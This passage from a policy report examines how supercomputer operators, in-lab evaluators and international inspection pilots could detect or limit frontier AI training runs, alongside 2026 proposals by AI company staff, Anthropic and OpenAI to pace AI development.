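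Every grant of computing time also limits how much a team can compute, because the scheduling software stops accepting the team's jobs when its GPU-hours run out. The limit exists to ration a scarce machine, but it would work the same way if it were set for another purpose. A 10²⁶-FLOP run on JUPITER would occupy the entire machine for four months, so its operator would almost certainly notice.

An outside inspector would need permission to enter the building, fit sensors and see the records. If something looked wrong, the inspector could only report it and hope that a government acted. The owner of the machine already controls the building, the network and the passwords, so it can refuse a suspicious job without having to prove anything to a foreign government. Owners also don't need a treaty to track their own hardware. Alphabet reportedly tracks the location of its own AI chips across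 all its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

Ownership also makes the cheapest detector, Rahman and Tajdari's, more useful. The main objection to their method is that an operator could falsify the chip's counters, but a EuroHPC operator would be using the counters to check its users and has no obvious reason to falsify them. The operator could notice an unexpected training run without reading anyone's data, which would suit LUMI-AI, where companies want their work kept private.

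This power doesn't reach companies with their own data centres, and a banned user can go to another provider. Commercial operators also lose money when they turn customers away. None of the shared European facilities is publicly known to have stopped a job because the model might be dangerous.

### The 2026 proposals to pace development

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter describes these tools as still to be developed, which is consistent with the state of the tests above.

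Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators in their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

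Evaluators inside the laboratory would have some of an operator's advantages, since they could see plans and internal records that a power meter can't capture. They would need this access to enforce the waiting period, because a model that helps with research is answering requests, which looks much like ordinary use from outside.

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies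 towards more reinforcement learning.

A limit on ability makes sense now that most of Anthropic's 2026 models have needed less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would be harder to check from outside than a limit on compute. Inspectors can count chips without access to a model, but to measure perplexity they would need the model and test text that its developer had not seen. They would also need to know that the company had shown them its strongest model. Agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic on a better measure would not solve that problem or bind developers in China.

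### What a pilot between states would have to show

Proposals such as the International Compute Governance Consortium and the Secure Chips Agreement assume that states can check one another's computing. Two or more governments could test this at one public supercomputer each, where there are fewer commercial secrets to protect.

The host would first declare its chips and let the visiting team confirm their number and location. The visiting team would then install its own sensors on several thousand linked chips. At times unknown to the visitors, the host would run undeclared training, some of it disguised. After several months, the governments would publish how much of this training the sensors detected, how often they raised false alarms and how much they slowed normal work. The host's security staff would also have to confirm that the visitors had learned nothing about the models or data.

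Ansari recommends holding the sensors to the standard used in nuclear inspections, where tampering doesn't have to be impossible but should leave evidence that inspectors can find later. But in the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared sites and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. A pilot at declared supercomputers would have the same blind spot unless the governments also looked for undeclared ones, for example with satellite images and electricity records.

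Finland and Sweden could probably run such a pilot without much trouble, but they already share a supercomputer and have little reason to cheat. A trial that included the United States and China would be far more informative, even with only a few hundred chips. The governments would also need to rehearse how soon the visitors may enter after an alarm, who can order the job to stop, and what the other side may do if the host refuses.
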